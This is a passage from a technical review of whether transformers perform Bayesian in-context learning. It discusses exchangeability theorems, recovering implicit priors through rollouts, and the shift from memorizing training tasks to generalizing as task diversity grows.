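
Feder and Urbanke's most informative experiments change the test conditions and compare the network's response with the exact forecaster's. They trained networks on sequences in which each of 64 labels stood for a pair (U, V), with eight values for each coordinate, under one fixed assignment. They then shuffled the labels in the test sequences without any signal to the network. A Bayesian with the training prior keeps reading the labels as two independent chains. Its regret never disappears, and it approaches

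H(U′ | U) + H(V′ | V) − H(U′, V′ | U, V)

where U′ and V′ are the next values and H is again entropy. The expression is the extra loss from forecasting the coordinates separately when they in fact depend on each other. In one setting the predicted limit was 2.237 bits. After 1,024 tokens the exact forecaster's regret was 2.299 bits, and the transformer's was 2.309. The network had thus acquired the weakness of the training prior along with its benefits, which a comparison on ordinary test data could not have revealed.

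However, any forecaster that learned two separate chains from the data would end up near this limit, so getting close to it doesn't show that a network is Bayesian. Shorter sequences are a harder test because the prior over transition probabilities still affects the forecast. At 32 tokens, the two-layer network was 0.209 bits from the exact forecaster, and larger networks reduced the gap to 0.062 bits.

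The same caution applies when the source changes partway through a sequence. Feder and Urbanke replaced the transition probabilities of one coordinate, or of both, after 256 tokens. The exact forecaster's extra regret is twice as large when both change. After 1,024 tokens this predicts 0.345 bits for a double change, and the transformer's figure was 0.350. They point out that any forecaster that handles the two coordinates separately and in the same way would show this doubling. The closeness of the two regret curves, before and after the change, is what supports the Bayesian comparison.

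Another test stays within the training family but looks only at predictions where the current token has never appeared before, so the sequence contains no example of what follows it. In one family of sources, the transition probabilities for all tokens come from a common base distribution, which a Bayesian forecaster can estimate from the other tokens. After 64 tokens in one setting, this lowered the exact Bayesian forecaster's loss by 0.799 bits relative to a uniform guess, and the transformer's by 0.793 bits. A network trained on sources with no unknown base distribution to learn gained almost nothing, as it should.

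The other test measured the value of token order. When a token recurs, a forecaster can raise the probability of whatever followed it last time, which helps only if transitions differ enough from token to token. Feder and Urbanke compared a normal transformer with one trained on shuffled sequences, which could learn token frequencies but not which tokens follow which. In one setting, the transformer gained 0.263 bits from order after 64 tokens, and the exact forecaster gained 0.262. Where every token had the same transition probabilities, using order increased the loss of both.

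These tests check several consequences of one prior on the same trained networks, so passing them by accident is less likely than matching average loss by accident. They still concern only outputs, and Feder and Urbanke state that agreement in loss doesn't establish that the network computes a posterior. Their networks had at most 26 million parameters and alphabets of at most 64 symbols, and the researchers knew the prior in every experiment because they had chosen it.

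## What it means for a predictor to have a prior, and how to recover it

If we have only a trained network and don't know the prior behind its training, we have to infer from its predictions whether any prior would produce them and, if so, which one. The answer depends on what counts as a task.

### One joint distribution for every network

An autoregressive model forecasts each observation from those before it. By the chain rule of probability, multiplying its forecasts along a sequence gives the probability of the whole sequence:

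P(y₁, …, yₙ) = P(y₁) × P(y₂ | y₁) × … × P(yₙ | y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

Laplace's rule, for example, gives heads, heads, tails a probability of 1/2 × 2/3 × 1/4 = 1/12. Any rule that gives a forecast after every possible history also defines exactly one probability distribution over infinite sequences (Fortini and Petrone, 2024, *Exchangeability, prediction and predictive modeling in Bayesian statistics*). This is the Ionescu-Tulcea theorem.

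Every autoregressive model, even an untrained one, holds a single precise belief in the sense that it gives a definite probability to events such as at least 60 heads in the next 100 flips. If we let a task be any distribution over sequences, we can describe this belief as a prior that puts all its probability on the distribution defined by the network's forecasts. A Bayesian with that prior makes the same predictions as the network on every prompt, but the match is trivial because the Bayesian is already certain of the task and so has nothing to learn about it.

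The claim that a network holds a prior is therefore meaningful only if it specifies the kind of task. For coins with a fixed bias, it means that the network's joint distribution is a weighted average of the distributions such coins produce, which need not be true.

### De Finetti's theorem

A sequence is exchangeable if its probability doesn't depend on the order of its observations. Under Laplace's rule, the three orderings of two heads and one tail all have probability 1/12. Every prior on the bias makes the flips exchangeable, since a coin of bias θ gives any sequence of n flips with k heads the probability θᵏ(1 − θ)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, regardless of order.

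The Italian statistician Bruno de Finetti proved the converse. If an infinite sequence of flips is exchangeable, there is exactly one prior π on the bias such that, for every n,

P(y₁, …, yₙ) = ∫ θᵏ(1 − θ)ⁿ⁻ᵏ dπ(θ)

As the sequence grows, the share of heads converges with probability 1, and π is the distribution of its limit. The theorem extends to observations with more than two values, where the task is a distribution over those values instead of a single bias. *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (Falck, Wang and Holmes, 2024) applies the theorem to in-context learning. A model's predictions correspond to Bayesian inference in which observations are independent given the task if and only if the model's joint distribution over observations is exchangeable.

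This holds even if nobody drew a coin at random. Fortini and Petrone give the example of an urn whose composition is fixed but unknown. Someone who considers the order of the draws uninformative will forecast as if a random process had picked the composition, even though none did. Similarly, a network can have a prior in de Finetti's sense without storing one.

Exchangeability requires forecasts that ignore the order of past observations, but this condition isn't sufficient. Fortini and Petrone state a second condition that, together with the first, is sufficient. After any history, the next two observations must be equally probable in either order. The earlier example of a network that forecasts heads with probability 0.9 after one head and 0.6 after two fails this second condition. After one head, it gives "heads, then tails" a probability of 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36, but "tails, then heads" can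 have a probability of at most 0.1, whatever the network forecasts after the tail.

The theorem also needs the sequence to be infinite, or at least extendable without limit. Suppose a bag holds one ball marked heads and one marked tails, and someone draws both without replacement. The two possible orders have probability 1/2 each, so the pair is exchangeable, but two heads never occur. A prior on the bias gives two heads zero probability only if it puts all its probability on a bias of 0, and then both draws would be tails.

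This matters in principle because trained networks have a maximum input length. In practice, the distribution of the first few observations in a long exchangeable sequence is close to one that some prior would give. *Finite Exchangeable Sequences* proves that, for the first k of n observations, the distance between the two is at most 2ck/n, where c is the number of possible values. If a network reads up to 511 coin flips and is exactly exchangeable over that range, some prior on the bias matches the network's probability for every event in the first ten flips to within 0.08.

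### Tasks in which order matters

For a network trained on Markov chains, where the next token depends on the current one, the right test is partial exchangeability rather than exchangeability. A process is partially exchangeable if any two sequences with the same first state and the same number of transitions of each type have equal probability. Diaconis and Freedman (1980) prove a version of de Finetti's theorem for this case in *De Finetti's Theorem for Markov Chains*. For example, HHTH and HTHH must have equal probability because both start with heads and contain one transition each from heads to heads, heads to tails and tails to heads. HHHT also has three heads, but its probability may differ because its transitions do.

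Diaconis and Freedman show that a recurrent process, one that keeps returning to its starting state, is a mixture of Markov chains if and only if it is partially exchangeable. The equivalence fails without recurrence. For example, a source that always produces exactly four heads and then tails forever is partially exchangeable, because no other sequence shares its first state and transition counts. But no mixture of Markov chains produces it, because a chain's next step depends only on its current state, not on how long it has been there. As with coins, there is an approximate result for finite sequences. Zaman (1986), in *A Finite Form of De Finetti's Theorem for Stationary Markov Exchangeability*, proves that a short stretch of a long sequence is nearly a mixture of Markov chains if the long sequence is stationary (its statistics don't change over time) and partially exchangeable.

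A network could thus have no prior over coin biases and still have one over transition probabilities.

### Many priors fit the same forecasts

De Finetti's prior is unique, but determining it requires forecasts after contexts of every length, because contexts up to any fixed length leave many possible priors. Let mⱼ be the prior's j-th moment, the average of θʲ under it. The probability of j heads in a row is mⱼ, so the forecast of heads after j heads is mⱼ₊₁/mⱼ. The forecasts after 0, 1, …, n heads therefore give the first n + 1 moments in turn. Other contexts of up to n flips add no information, because expanding the powers of 1 − θ turns every forecast into a ratio of sums of the same moments.

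Statisticians have known an equivalent result since 1963, which Ye and Bickel (2021), in *Binomial Mixture Model With U-shape Constraint*, describe as an identifiability problem. If each coin gets m flips, even an unlimited supply of coins reveals only the first m moments of the distribution of biases. (A context of n flips plus the flip being forecast makes m equal to n + 1.)

A bag with equal numbers of coins of bias 0.211 and 0.789 has the same first three moments as the uniform prior, so the two give identical forecasts after every context of up to two flips:

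| Context | Uniform prior | Two kinds of coin |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| One head | 0.667 | 0.667 |
| Two heads | 0.750 | 0.750 |
| Three heads | 0.800 | 0.778 |
| 7 heads in 10 flips | 0.667 | 0.786 |

Longer contexts only require more kinds of coin. By a standard result in numerical integration, a suitable bag with 51 kinds of coin matches the first 101 moments of the uniform prior, so its forecasts agree exactly with Laplace's rule after every context of up to 100 flips. Even a perfect match over 100 flips therefore can't show whether a network's implicit prior is smooth or consists of 51 spikes.

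This hardly matters for many purposes, since 51 well-placed spikes cover the range from 0 to 1 fairly evenly. Ye and Bickel prove that the distribution of observed head frequencies approaches the distribution of biases at least as fast as 1/√m, where the gap is the average distance probability would have to move to turn one into the other. Priors that agree on long sequences must therefore be close by the same measure.

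Knowing the form of the prior also helps to recover it. *Mixtures of Experts Models* (2018) gives the example of a bag with two kinds of coin, where the unknowns are the two biases and the proportion of coins that are of the first kind. Two flips per coin can give 0, 1 or 2 heads, and because the frequencies of these counts sum to one, they provide only two independent equations. A third flip per coin adds the third equation needed to recover all three unknowns.

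Comparing only average predictions loses more information. Aswadi and colleagues give an example with two regression coefficients and a single observation, in which both inputs are 1 and the output is 1. They compare a bell-curve prior on the coefficients with a "spike-and-slab" prior, which gives each coefficient a substantial chance of being at or near zero. After the observation, both posteriors have a mean of 0.5 for each coefficient, so both predict an average output of 0 when the new inputs are 1 and −1. But the bell-curve forecast has a single peak, while the spike-and-slab forecast has two, because probably only one coefficient matters and it could be either.

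Several studies of in-context regression trained networks to output a single number, so they could compare only such averages. A full forecast distribution would separate these two priors. It wouldn't help for a coin, because the forecast after a given context gives only the posterior mean of the bias and doesn't show how wide the posterior is. Falck and colleagues make this point about yes-or-no data in general, and add that whole sequences sampled from the model do identify the distribution over the bias.

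### Predictive Monte Carlo

De Finetti's theorem suggests how to use those sequences. The prior is the distribution of the long-run share of heads, so one can let the model generate long sequences and record the shares. Statisticians call this predictive Monte Carlo. Fortini and Petrone describe it for predictive rules in general, and Aswadi and colleagues apply it to trained transformers:

1. Start from an empty prompt to sample the implicit prior, or from a given prompt to sample the implicit posterior.
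2. Get the model's forecast, sample the next observation from it, and add that observation to the prompt.
3. Repeat step 2 for several hundred observations. The completed sequence is called a rollout.
4. Estimate the task from the rollout, for example by the share of heads.
5. Run many independent rollouts and plot the estimates as a histogram.

Suppose the model follows Laplace's rule exactly and starts with no data. After two sampled flips, the shares 0, 1/2 and 1 have probability 1/3 each. After N flips, all N + 1 possible shares are equally probable, so the histogram is flat, as it should be for a uniform prior. This result depends on the feedback in step 2. If every flip came from the model's first forecast of 0.5, the shares would cluster around 0.5. With feedback, an early run of heads raises the later forecasts, so each rollout behaves like a coin with its own bias.

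Aswadi and colleagues first tried this on a small transformer trained on flips of coins with uniformly distributed biases, using 1,000 rollouts of 450 flips each. With an empty prompt, the histogram closely followed the uniform prior. With a prompt of 5 heads in 32 flips, it closely followed the exact posterior, which has a mean of 0.18.

The method uses only predictions, although they present it as a way to look directly at a network's beliefs about tasks instead of comparing predictions. It can't distinguish priors that give the same predictions in every context the rollouts reach. With rollouts of three flips, the two-coin bag in the table would look just like the uniform prior, but with 450 flips it would show two humps about 0.02 wide. The method improves on comparing forecasts at a single position because each rollout combines forecasts from hundreds of contexts.

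Regression also requires choosing a distribution for the inputs. A prior-data fitted network predicts outputs for given inputs but doesn't model the inputs, so it can't generate a complete dataset. Aswadi and colleagues sampled the inputs from the same normal distribution as in training, but no such distribution is available for a real table of patients or houses.

### When the estimates count as draws from a posterior

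If the network's joint distribution is exactly exchangeable, the histogram approaches the true implicit prior or posterior as rollouts get longer and more numerous. Trained networks are at best approximately exchangeable, so statisticians have looked for weaker conditions. The best known is the martingale property, which requires the model's current forecast to equal the average of its forecasts after seeing further data sampled from the model itself. Laplace's rule has this property. After 7 heads in 10 flips, its forecast for heads is 2/3. Another head would move the forecast to 9/13 and a tail would move it to 8/13, and the average of these, weighted 2/3 and 1/3, is 2/3.

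Fortini and Petrone explain that a model with the martingale property needn't be exchangeable, but its forecasts converge, and its observations are nearly exchangeable far enough into a sequence. Predictive Monte Carlo samples from the posterior over the limit. Without some such condition, the forecasts might keep drifting, and a histogram taken after 450 steps would differ from one taken after 5,000. A later section covers networks that fail tests of this condition.

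Fortini, Petrone and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Decomposition for Bayes-Filtered Transformers via Bayesian Predictive Inference*, avoid rollouts altogether. They estimate the width of the posterior from how much the forecast moved as the actual data came in. Let gₖ be the forecast of heads after k flips. For a coin, the posterior over the bias is then approximately a bell curve with mean gₙ and variance Vₙ/n, where

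Vₙ = (1/n) Σ k²(gₖ − gₖ₋₁)², summed over k from 1 to n

Forecasts that still move a lot late in the sequence imply a wide posterior. The formula gives a standard deviation of 0.11 for Laplace's rule on the run HHTHHHTHTH, which is close to the exact posterior's 0.13 given only ten flips. For a trained transformer on 200 flips, the bell curve closely matched the exact posterior.

This takes about one forward pass per observation, compared with 450,000 for the coin rollouts above, and it doesn't require imagined inputs. Fortini and colleagues prove that the approximation holds under weaker conditions than the martingale property, and their diagnostics on a small coin-flip transformer were consistent with those conditions. But the approximation assumes large n, so it can't recover the prior, which is the case with no data. It also always yields a bell curve, so it can't show a posterior with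 two peaks. A narrow curve can mean that the model has little uncertainty about the task, but Fortini and Petrone point out that a model that has failed to learn, and so never changes its forecasts, would also produce one.

### Urns, regression and Markov chains

In their main experiments, Aswadi and colleagues used networks trained on a small, fixed collection of tasks. The implicit prior of such a network has two natural candidates. One contains only the tasks seen in training, and the Bayesian with this prior is called the memorizing predictor. The other is the wider distribution from which those tasks were drawn, and the Bayesian with that prior is called the generalizing predictor. The urns extend the coin from two outcomes to 12 colors.

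| | Urns | Regression | Markov chains |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hidden task | Shares of 12 colors | 8 coefficients | Transition probabilities among 10 states |
| Number of training tasks | 8 | 8 | 4 |
| Prompt length | 16 | 8 | 8 |
| Sampled observations per rollout | 239 | 56 | 400 |
| Recovered posterior, prompt from a training task | Memorizing | Memorizing | Memorizing, less closely |
| Recovered posterior, prompt from a new task | Memorizing | Neither | Memorizing, less closely |

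In all three families, rollouts from an empty prompt recovered the training tasks. Aswadi and colleagues suggest two plausible causes for the looser match for Markov chains. The task has 90 free parameters, compared with 11 for the urns, but the networks were about the same size. Their reference posteriors also left out the information in the first state of each sequence, a noticeable omission when the prompt has only eight states.

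As the number of training tasks grew, the recovered posteriors moved from the memorizing predictor toward the generalizing one (the next section examines this shift). For the urns, the shift appeared in the rollouts but not in the forecasts on the 16-draw prompts. Aswadi and colleagues attribute the difference to position, since the network's forecasts are closer to the memorizing predictor's early in a sequence. If a network follows one prior early in a sequence and another later, no single prior fits all its forecasts, and the recovered posterior reflects the later behavior as well as what the network had inferred from the prompt.

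The regression network's response to new tasks is the only result that clearly matches neither candidate. Either the network departs from both or the method fails. The method could fail if the network's joint distribution violates the conditions under which rollout estimates count as posterior draws. Aswadi and colleagues know of no practical test of those conditions for trained networks. They argue that when the histogram matches a known posterior, the match is evidence that the method works, but that argument doesn't apply to a mismatch.

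The short rollouts may also have contributed to the mismatch. The coefficients are estimated from the whole completed sequence, including the prompt, which here supplies 8 of the 64 pairs. Even if a predictor had memorized the training tasks perfectly and continued the sequence according to one of them, the estimates would shift about an eighth of the way toward the new task. That is around 0.1 in a typical coefficient, compared with a spread of 1 between tasks, so it could explain a small mismatch but not a large one. The shift disappears when the prompt comes from a training task, and it would be smaller for the urns and Markov chains, where the prompt makes up only 6% and 2% of the sequence. Longer rollouts, or estimates that leave out the prompt, would show how much this shift contributes.

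A genuine departure from both predictors would not be surprising. *A Research Question*, a note on the behavior that training leaves undetermined, describes a hypothetical model trained on two kinds of sequence, in which one symbol appears either a third or two thirds of the time, and tested on a sequence in which it appears half the time. If the test sequence is long, an exact Bayesian with the training prior becomes nearly certain of one of the two rates, depending on which symbol has appeared more often so far. It then forecasts 2/3 or 1/3 and loses an average of 0.75 nats per symbol, whereas a constant forecast of 0.5 would lose 0.69. Long, evenly split sequences almost never occur in training or in rollouts from an empty prompt, so two networks with the same recovered prior could respond to them differently.

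## Which prior is learned as the number of training tasks grows

Training on a fixed set of tasks favors the memorizing predictor, whose prior covers only those tasks. But when the set is large enough, networks learn the generalizing predictor's wider prior instead. With medium-sized sets, they often learn the wider prior early in training and lose it later.

### A fixed collection of regression problems

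*Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* (Raventós, Paul and colleagues, 2023) studied this shift in linear regression. A task is a vector w of eight coefficients. Each input x is a list of eight numbers drawn from a standard normal distribution, and the output is w·x plus normal noise with variance 0.25. A prompt holds up to 16 input-output pairs from one task, and the network predicts each output from its input and the pairs before it.

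Before training, the researchers drew M coefficient vectors from a Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and variance 1 in every coefficient, and they kept those vectors fixed for the whole run. Each training sequence used one of the M vectors, picked at random, with new inputs and new noise, so no sequence repeated, but with M = 32 the training data contained only 32 tasks. They trained the main network, an eight-layer transformer, on 128 million sequences.

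Training minimized squared error, so the best output is the posterior mean. The memorizing predictor computes it from a prior that gives each training vector wᵢ a probability of 1/M. Its estimate of the task is a weighted average of the training vectors:

ŵ = Σᵢ pᵢwᵢ, with pᵢ proportional to exp(−Σⱼ (yⱼ − wᵢ·xⱼ)² / 2σ²)

Here j indexes the pairs seen so far, σ² is the noise variance, and pᵢ is the posterior probability of task i. The prediction for a new input x is ŵ·x.

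The generalizing predictor starts from the Gaussian distribution over all possible vectors. Its posterior mean is the formula known as ridge regression:

ŵ = (XᵀX + σ²I)⁻¹Xᵀy

The rows of X are the observed inputs, and y lists the observed outputs. Ridge regression is ordinary least squares with shrinkage toward zero that weakens as pairs accumulate. It does not use the training vectors.

An example with one coefficient shows how much the two estimates can differ. Suppose training used only the slopes −1 and 0.5, and the prompt contains the single pair x = 1, y = 1.5. This pair is about 36,000 times more likely under the slope 0.5 than under −1, so the memorizing estimate is 0.5. The ridge estimate is 1.5/1.25 = 1.2. After ten such pairs, the ridge estimate is 1.46, but the memorizing estimate is still 0.5 because an average of the training slopes must lie between −1 and 0.5.

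### The threshold

With up to about 64 training tasks, the network's error closely followed that of the memorizing predictor. The network did very well on new sequences from the training tasks and badly on new tasks. With more training tasks, its error moved away from the memorizing predictor's and approached that of ridge regression on both training and new tasks.

To test whether this gradual drift hides a sharper change, Raventós and colleagues kept M fixed and increased the number of sequences per task, by enlarging each batch or training for longer. For M up to 2¹⁴ (16,384), the extra data moved the network toward the memorizing predictor. From 2¹⁵ (32,768) upward, it moved the network closer to ridge regression, even though one would expect more data from the same tasks to favor memorization at any M. Raventós and colleagues therefore place a threshold between these two values, and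 they argue that the change would become perfectly sharp with unlimited sequences per task.

They also tested vectors partway between two training vectors. With 2⁵ training tasks, the network did as poorly at the midpoint as the memorizing predictor. With 2¹⁰ tasks, it did better there than the memorizing predictor but worse than ridge regression, and with 2¹⁵ it matched ridge regression.

The result is puzzling because, by the earlier derivation, the memorizing predictor minimizes the training loss for every finite M. Above the threshold, the network has a higher training loss than the memorizing predictor, and its predictions are those of a Bayesian whose prior is not the distribution sampled during training.

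In eight dimensions, 32,768 vectors are still sparse enough that the two predictors differ noticeably. Suppose both predictors gave full forecast distributions and we scored them by log loss. Over a sequence of 16 outputs, the memorizing predictor's loss would exceed that of a predictor given the true task by at most ln 32,768, or 10.4 nats, because its prior gives that task a probability of 1/32,768. With the Gaussian prior, the excess would be about 15.4 nats, which is at least 5 nats more per sequence.

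### Generalization that fades

Below the threshold, the wider prior can appear during training and then disappear. Raventós and colleagues saw the distance to ridge regression on new tasks fall early in training and then rise. The training step at which this distance was smallest grew roughly as M^0.47, so quadrupling the number of tasks nearly doubled it.

Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) examined this in detail in *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, using a two-layer network and half the noise variance. They credit Panwar and colleagues with observing it in regression earlier. With very few tasks, the network went more or less directly to the memorizing predictor. With 16 to 128 tasks, its loss on new tasks fell toward that of ridge regression and then climbed to that of the memorizing predictor, a pattern researchers call transient generalization.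 With 182 or 256 tasks, it finished between the two predictors, and with 362 or more it went to ridge regression and stayed there.

Comparing a network with two references chosen in advance can make those references look more important than they are. To guard against this, Carroll and colleagues recorded all their networks' outputs on one shared set of sequences throughout training and extracted the main directions in which the outputs varied. The second direction tracked the difference between ridge regression and the memorizing predictor, although the analysis used neither. The first two directions together explained only 27.5% of the variation, so they miss much of what the networks did.

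Park, Lubana and colleagues (2024), in *Competition Dynamics Shape Algorithmic Phases of In-Context Learning*, trained a two-layer transformer on sequences from a fixed set of 4 to 2,048 Markov chains with ten states each. They describe its behavior with four algorithms. Two weight the training chains by how well they fit the prompt, and the other two estimate probabilities from the prompt alone. Within each pair, one algorithm counts single states and the other counts transitions between states.

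Park and colleagues note that weighting the training chains is Bayesian with a prior over those chains, and that estimating from the prompt is Bayesian with a prior over all chains. This is true of the two algorithms that count transitions. But the algorithm that weights training chains by single-state counts does not follow Bayes' rule for any set of Markov chains, because it scores each chain as if the order of states didn't matter and then predicts using that chain's transitions.

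With an intermediate number of chains, the network first weighted training chains, then estimated transitions from the prompt, and then slowly returned to weighting training chains. A weighted average of the four algorithms reproduced its predictions almost perfectly at each stage. The researchers fitted the weights using only sequences from training chains, yet the same weights predicted the fall and rise in the network's error on new chains. This is good evidence that the average describes the network's behavior and isn't just flexible enough to fit it.

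### What the threshold depends on

| Setting | Network | Number of tasks at which behavior changes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Regression, Raventós and colleagues | 8 layers | 16,384 to 32,768 |
| Regression, Raventós and colleagues | 4 layers, half as wide | 2,048 to 4,096 |
| Regression, Carroll and colleagues | 2 layers | 128 to 362 |
| Markov chains, Park and colleagues | 2 layers | about 64 |
| Markov chains, Park and colleagues | 2 layers, four times as wide | about 1,024 |

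The criteria differ between rows. Raventós and colleagues look at the direction in which extra data moves the network, Carroll and colleagues at where training ends, and Park and colleagues at whether the transition-estimating algorithm ever dominates. But the first two rows share a criterion, as do the last two, and in each pair the network with more capacity keeps memorizing up to a larger number of tasks. Adding width or depth raised the threshold for the small regression network, but widening the eight-layer network had no visible effect.

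Weight decay, a penalty that keeps a network's weights small, consistently lowered the threshold as Raventós and colleagues increased the penalty over three orders of magnitude. It therefore discouraged memorizing, but it also left the network further from ridge regression above the threshold.

Each doubling of the number of coefficients, from 8 to 16 to 32, roughly doubled the threshold, from about 2¹⁴ to 2¹⁵ to 2¹⁶ training tasks. By contrast, the memorizing predictor would approach ridge regression only if the training vectors covered the space of possible vectors, and the number needed for that grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

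Simpler architectures can be solved mathematically, and they give very different thresholds. For transformers with linear attention, a simplified form of attention, Lu and colleagues found a transition when the number of tasks equals the number of input dimensions. *Pretrain-Test Task Alignment Governs Generalization in In-Context Learning* (2025) confirms that this transition persists when the training tasks have structure, and that its location doesn't depend on the test tasks. But a linear network can't reproduce the memorizing predictor exactly, as Cagnetta and Christensen (2026) point out in *In-Context Learning Before Specialisation*, so memorizing benefits it less.

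*In-context Learning of Single-index Targets* (2026) compares a kernel learner, whose internal features stay fixed, with a feature learner, which adapts its features during training. For both learners, training on more tasks narrowed the gap between performance on training tasks and on new tasks. However, the kernel learner became less accurate on the training tasks, while the feature learner mainly improved on new ones. The same tasks can therefore lead different architectures to different compromises between performance on training tasks and on new ones.

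### Fit against complexity

Carroll and colleagues explain the fading with a result about Bayesian inference over a network's weights. Take two settings of the weights, one approximating ridge regression and the other the memorizing predictor. After n training examples, the log of the posterior odds in favor of memorizing is roughly

n × (loss advantage of memorizing) − ln n × (extra complexity of memorizing)

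The complexity term uses the local learning coefficient, an effective count of the parameters that a solution constrains. Since the loss term grows with n and the complexity term only with ln n, the simpler solution is favored at first and the more accurate one eventually. If memorizing lowered the loss by 0.01 per example and had a coefficient 50 higher, the crossover would come at about 55,000 examples. Halving the loss advantage would delay it to about 117,000. Adding training tasks shrinks the loss advantage of memorizing and increases what the network must store, and both effects delay the crossover.

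Their measurements partly support this. Among networks that ended up memorizing, the estimated complexity rose with the number of tasks and overtook that of ridge regression around where transient generalization begins. Above 32 tasks it unexpectedly levelled off, which they take as a sign that the trained networks may only partly approximate the memorizing predictor.

Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, turned the same idea into numerical predictions for three settings: urns, linear regression and a classification problem. They model the network's forecast as a weighted average of the memorizing and generalizing predictors. After N training steps on M tasks, the log of the ratio of the memorizing weight to the generalizing weight is

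γN^(1−α) × ΔL(M) − ln 2 × (C_mem^β − C_gen^β)

ΔL(M) is the memorizing predictor's loss advantage on sequences from the training tasks. The two C's measure the predictors' complexity, which the researchers estimate by running several compression programs on the code and data each predictor needs and taking the smallest result. The memorizing predictor needs a table of all M tasks, so its C grows with M. The researchers set α, β and γ by fitting the formula to the network's forecasts.

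With three constants fitted per experimental configuration, the formula tracked the networks' behavior across many numbers of tasks and lengths of training. On average, its correlation with the networks' outputs was 0.97 for the urns, its R² was 0.97 for regression, and its agreement was 0.92 for classification. The formula also implies that the time until memorizing takes over grows faster than linearly with the number of tasks, as it did in the urn networks. Widening the network's internal layers led to more memorizing, which the formula represents with a smaller β, meaning a lighter penalty on complexity.

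These fits are impressive, but they cover only sequences from training tasks. Wurgaft and colleagues leave new tasks, where the memorizing and generalizing predictors differ most, for later work.

### Whether memorizing always wins in the end

Both explanations imply that memorizing should eventually prevail for any finite number of tasks M, since its loss advantage never vanishes. Raventós and colleagues concluded that it does not when M is large. They trained their small network four times longer to check whether it needed more time, and the threshold didn't move. Below the threshold, the turning point followed a steady trend as M grew, but the trend no longer held near the threshold.

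Wurgaft and colleagues dispute this. In their experiments, networks trained on many tasks kept moving toward the memorizing predictor, though very slowly. Part of the conflict may come from the different measures used. Raventós and colleagues track a network's distance to ridge regression, while Wurgaft and colleagues track how much closer it is to one predictor than to the other. For example, a network's distance to ridge regression might fall from 0.10 to 0.06 while its distance to the memorizing predictor falls from 0.30 to 0.24. The network would then be closer to ridge regression, but the gap between the two distances would have shrunk from 0.20 to 0.18. This could happen in a network that is still reducing its general errors.

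Carroll and colleagues consider several reasons why fading might stop at some number of tasks. The network may lack the capacity to memorize well enough to gain anything, or training may be too short. The network may also lose the ability to change, since many of its weights collapse toward zero late in training. They reach no firm conclusion, but they count one observation as evidence against training being too short: near the threshold, the turning point doesn't come close to the end of training.

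*Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) reconciles the two sides by separating two thresholds in the number of training tasks. Above the first, the network generalizes before it memorizes, because more tasks slow down memorizing while the generalizing mechanism still forms in about the same time. This generalization fades with further training unless the number of tasks also exceeds the second threshold, which probably reflects a limit on how many distinct tasks a network can encode and retrieve. *Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning* (2026) derives a related pattern from a mathematical model, in which loss on test tasks rises during training when tasks are few and falls steadily when they are many.

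Cagnetta and Christensen give the most exact theory for the urn setting. Each of D urns has its own proportions of K colors, and the training data consist of N sequences of T draws. The generalizing predictor extends Laplace's rule of succession to K colors. After t draws, of which c had a given color, it gives that color a probability of (c + 1)/(t + K). This rule is nearly linear in the counts, so a learner can learn it by fitting about K² numbers, regardless of how many urns there are. Memorizing the urns requires learning D(K − 1) proportions. In one of their experiments, with 32 colors and 512 urns, the generalizing predictor requires about 1,000 numbers and memorizing requires about 16,000.

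They then ask how fast the best possible learner could memorize. Its average loss per draw exceeds that of the memorizing predictor by about

D(K − 1) / 2NT

which is 0.05 nats once there are ten training draws for every unknown proportion. One-layer transformers learned the proportions at this scale and at the predicted rate, with no constants fitted. Their loss on new urns first fell to that of the generalizing predictor and later rose. In this setting, then, generalization is a stage that ends when the data suffice to identify the training tasks.

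### A new prior, a poor fit or a prior over predictors

On one reading of these results, the implicit prior changes from the prior over training tasks to the Gaussian prior once the number of tasks passes the threshold. Aswadi and colleagues' rollouts support this reading, since the threshold and the fading appear in the recovered priors and posteriors as well as in predictions. Another experiment shows that the network doesn't fall back on ridge regression by default. Raventós and colleagues drew the coefficients from a Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails than a Gaussian, so ridge regression was no longer optimal for new tasks. The network again passed a threshold between 2¹⁴ and 2¹⁵ tasks, beyond which more data brought it closer to the best performance for Laplace tasks.

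The wider prior must therefore have come from the training tasks. This is plausible because 32,768 draws carry a lot of information about the distribution behind them. A statistician summarizing those vectors would probably report the mean and covariance of a Gaussian, which take 44 numbers, rather than all 262,144 coefficients.

Saying that the network has the training prior but fits it badly accurately describes its training loss, but doesn't explain why the error takes this particular form. The effect of capacity on the threshold supports the poor-fit explanation. But a network that merely remembered its tasks imprecisely should behave as if each training vector were a small cloud. Raventós and colleagues tested such a predictor by replacing each vector in the memorizing prior with a Gaussian cloud of the width that worked best on new tasks. From 2¹³ training tasks onward, the network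 still outperformed this predictor on new tasks. They also averaged the weights of a network trained on a finite number of tasks with those of one trained on unlimited tasks. Above about 2¹³ tasks, the averaged network's training loss was hardly worse than that of the two originals, which suggests that both had found nearly the same solution.

In the remaining view, the learner has a single prior over the whole set of training tasks. Suppose a forecaster knows that a bag contains D coins, each with a bias drawn uniformly, but doesn't know the biases. The forecaster uses Laplace's rule for the first sequence of flips from the bag. After thousands of sequences, most of them close to either 20% or 80% heads, the forecaster treats a new sequence as coming from one of two kinds of coin. The prior for the new sequence has changed from uniform to two spikes, but the forecaster has only applied Bayes'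 rule to a single prior over what the bag contains. Cagnetta and Christensen's ideal learner works this way. Wurgaft and colleagues use a coarser version, with two predictors in place of all possible bags and a preference for simple predictors.

This view explains the most, because it predicts when each predictor should dominate. It also resolves part of the disagreement over the word "Bayesian". Raventós and colleagues call the network above the threshold non-Bayesian because it departs from the optimum for its training distribution. Wurgaft and colleagues reply that the useful question is which assumptions would make the network Bayesian.

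However, the higher-level prior doesn't explain everything. In the regression experiment at 2¹⁵ tasks, the network saw about 2 billion outputs for 262,144 unknown coefficients, or nearly 8,000 outputs per coefficient. If anything like the urn formula holds for regression, an ideal learner would have identified the training vectors very early. In that case, the network stayed at ridge regression because of its architecture or optimizer, not because it lacked evidence. The formula of Wurgaft and colleagues also departs from strict Bayesian inference. In the formula, evidence grows as N^(1−α), which is slower than the growth proportional to N that a strict Bayesian would see when comparing two fixed predictors. Carroll and colleagues accordingly suggest that the threshold may reflect non-Bayesian training rather than non-Bayesian in-context learning.

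### Whether a shifting prior amounts to a set

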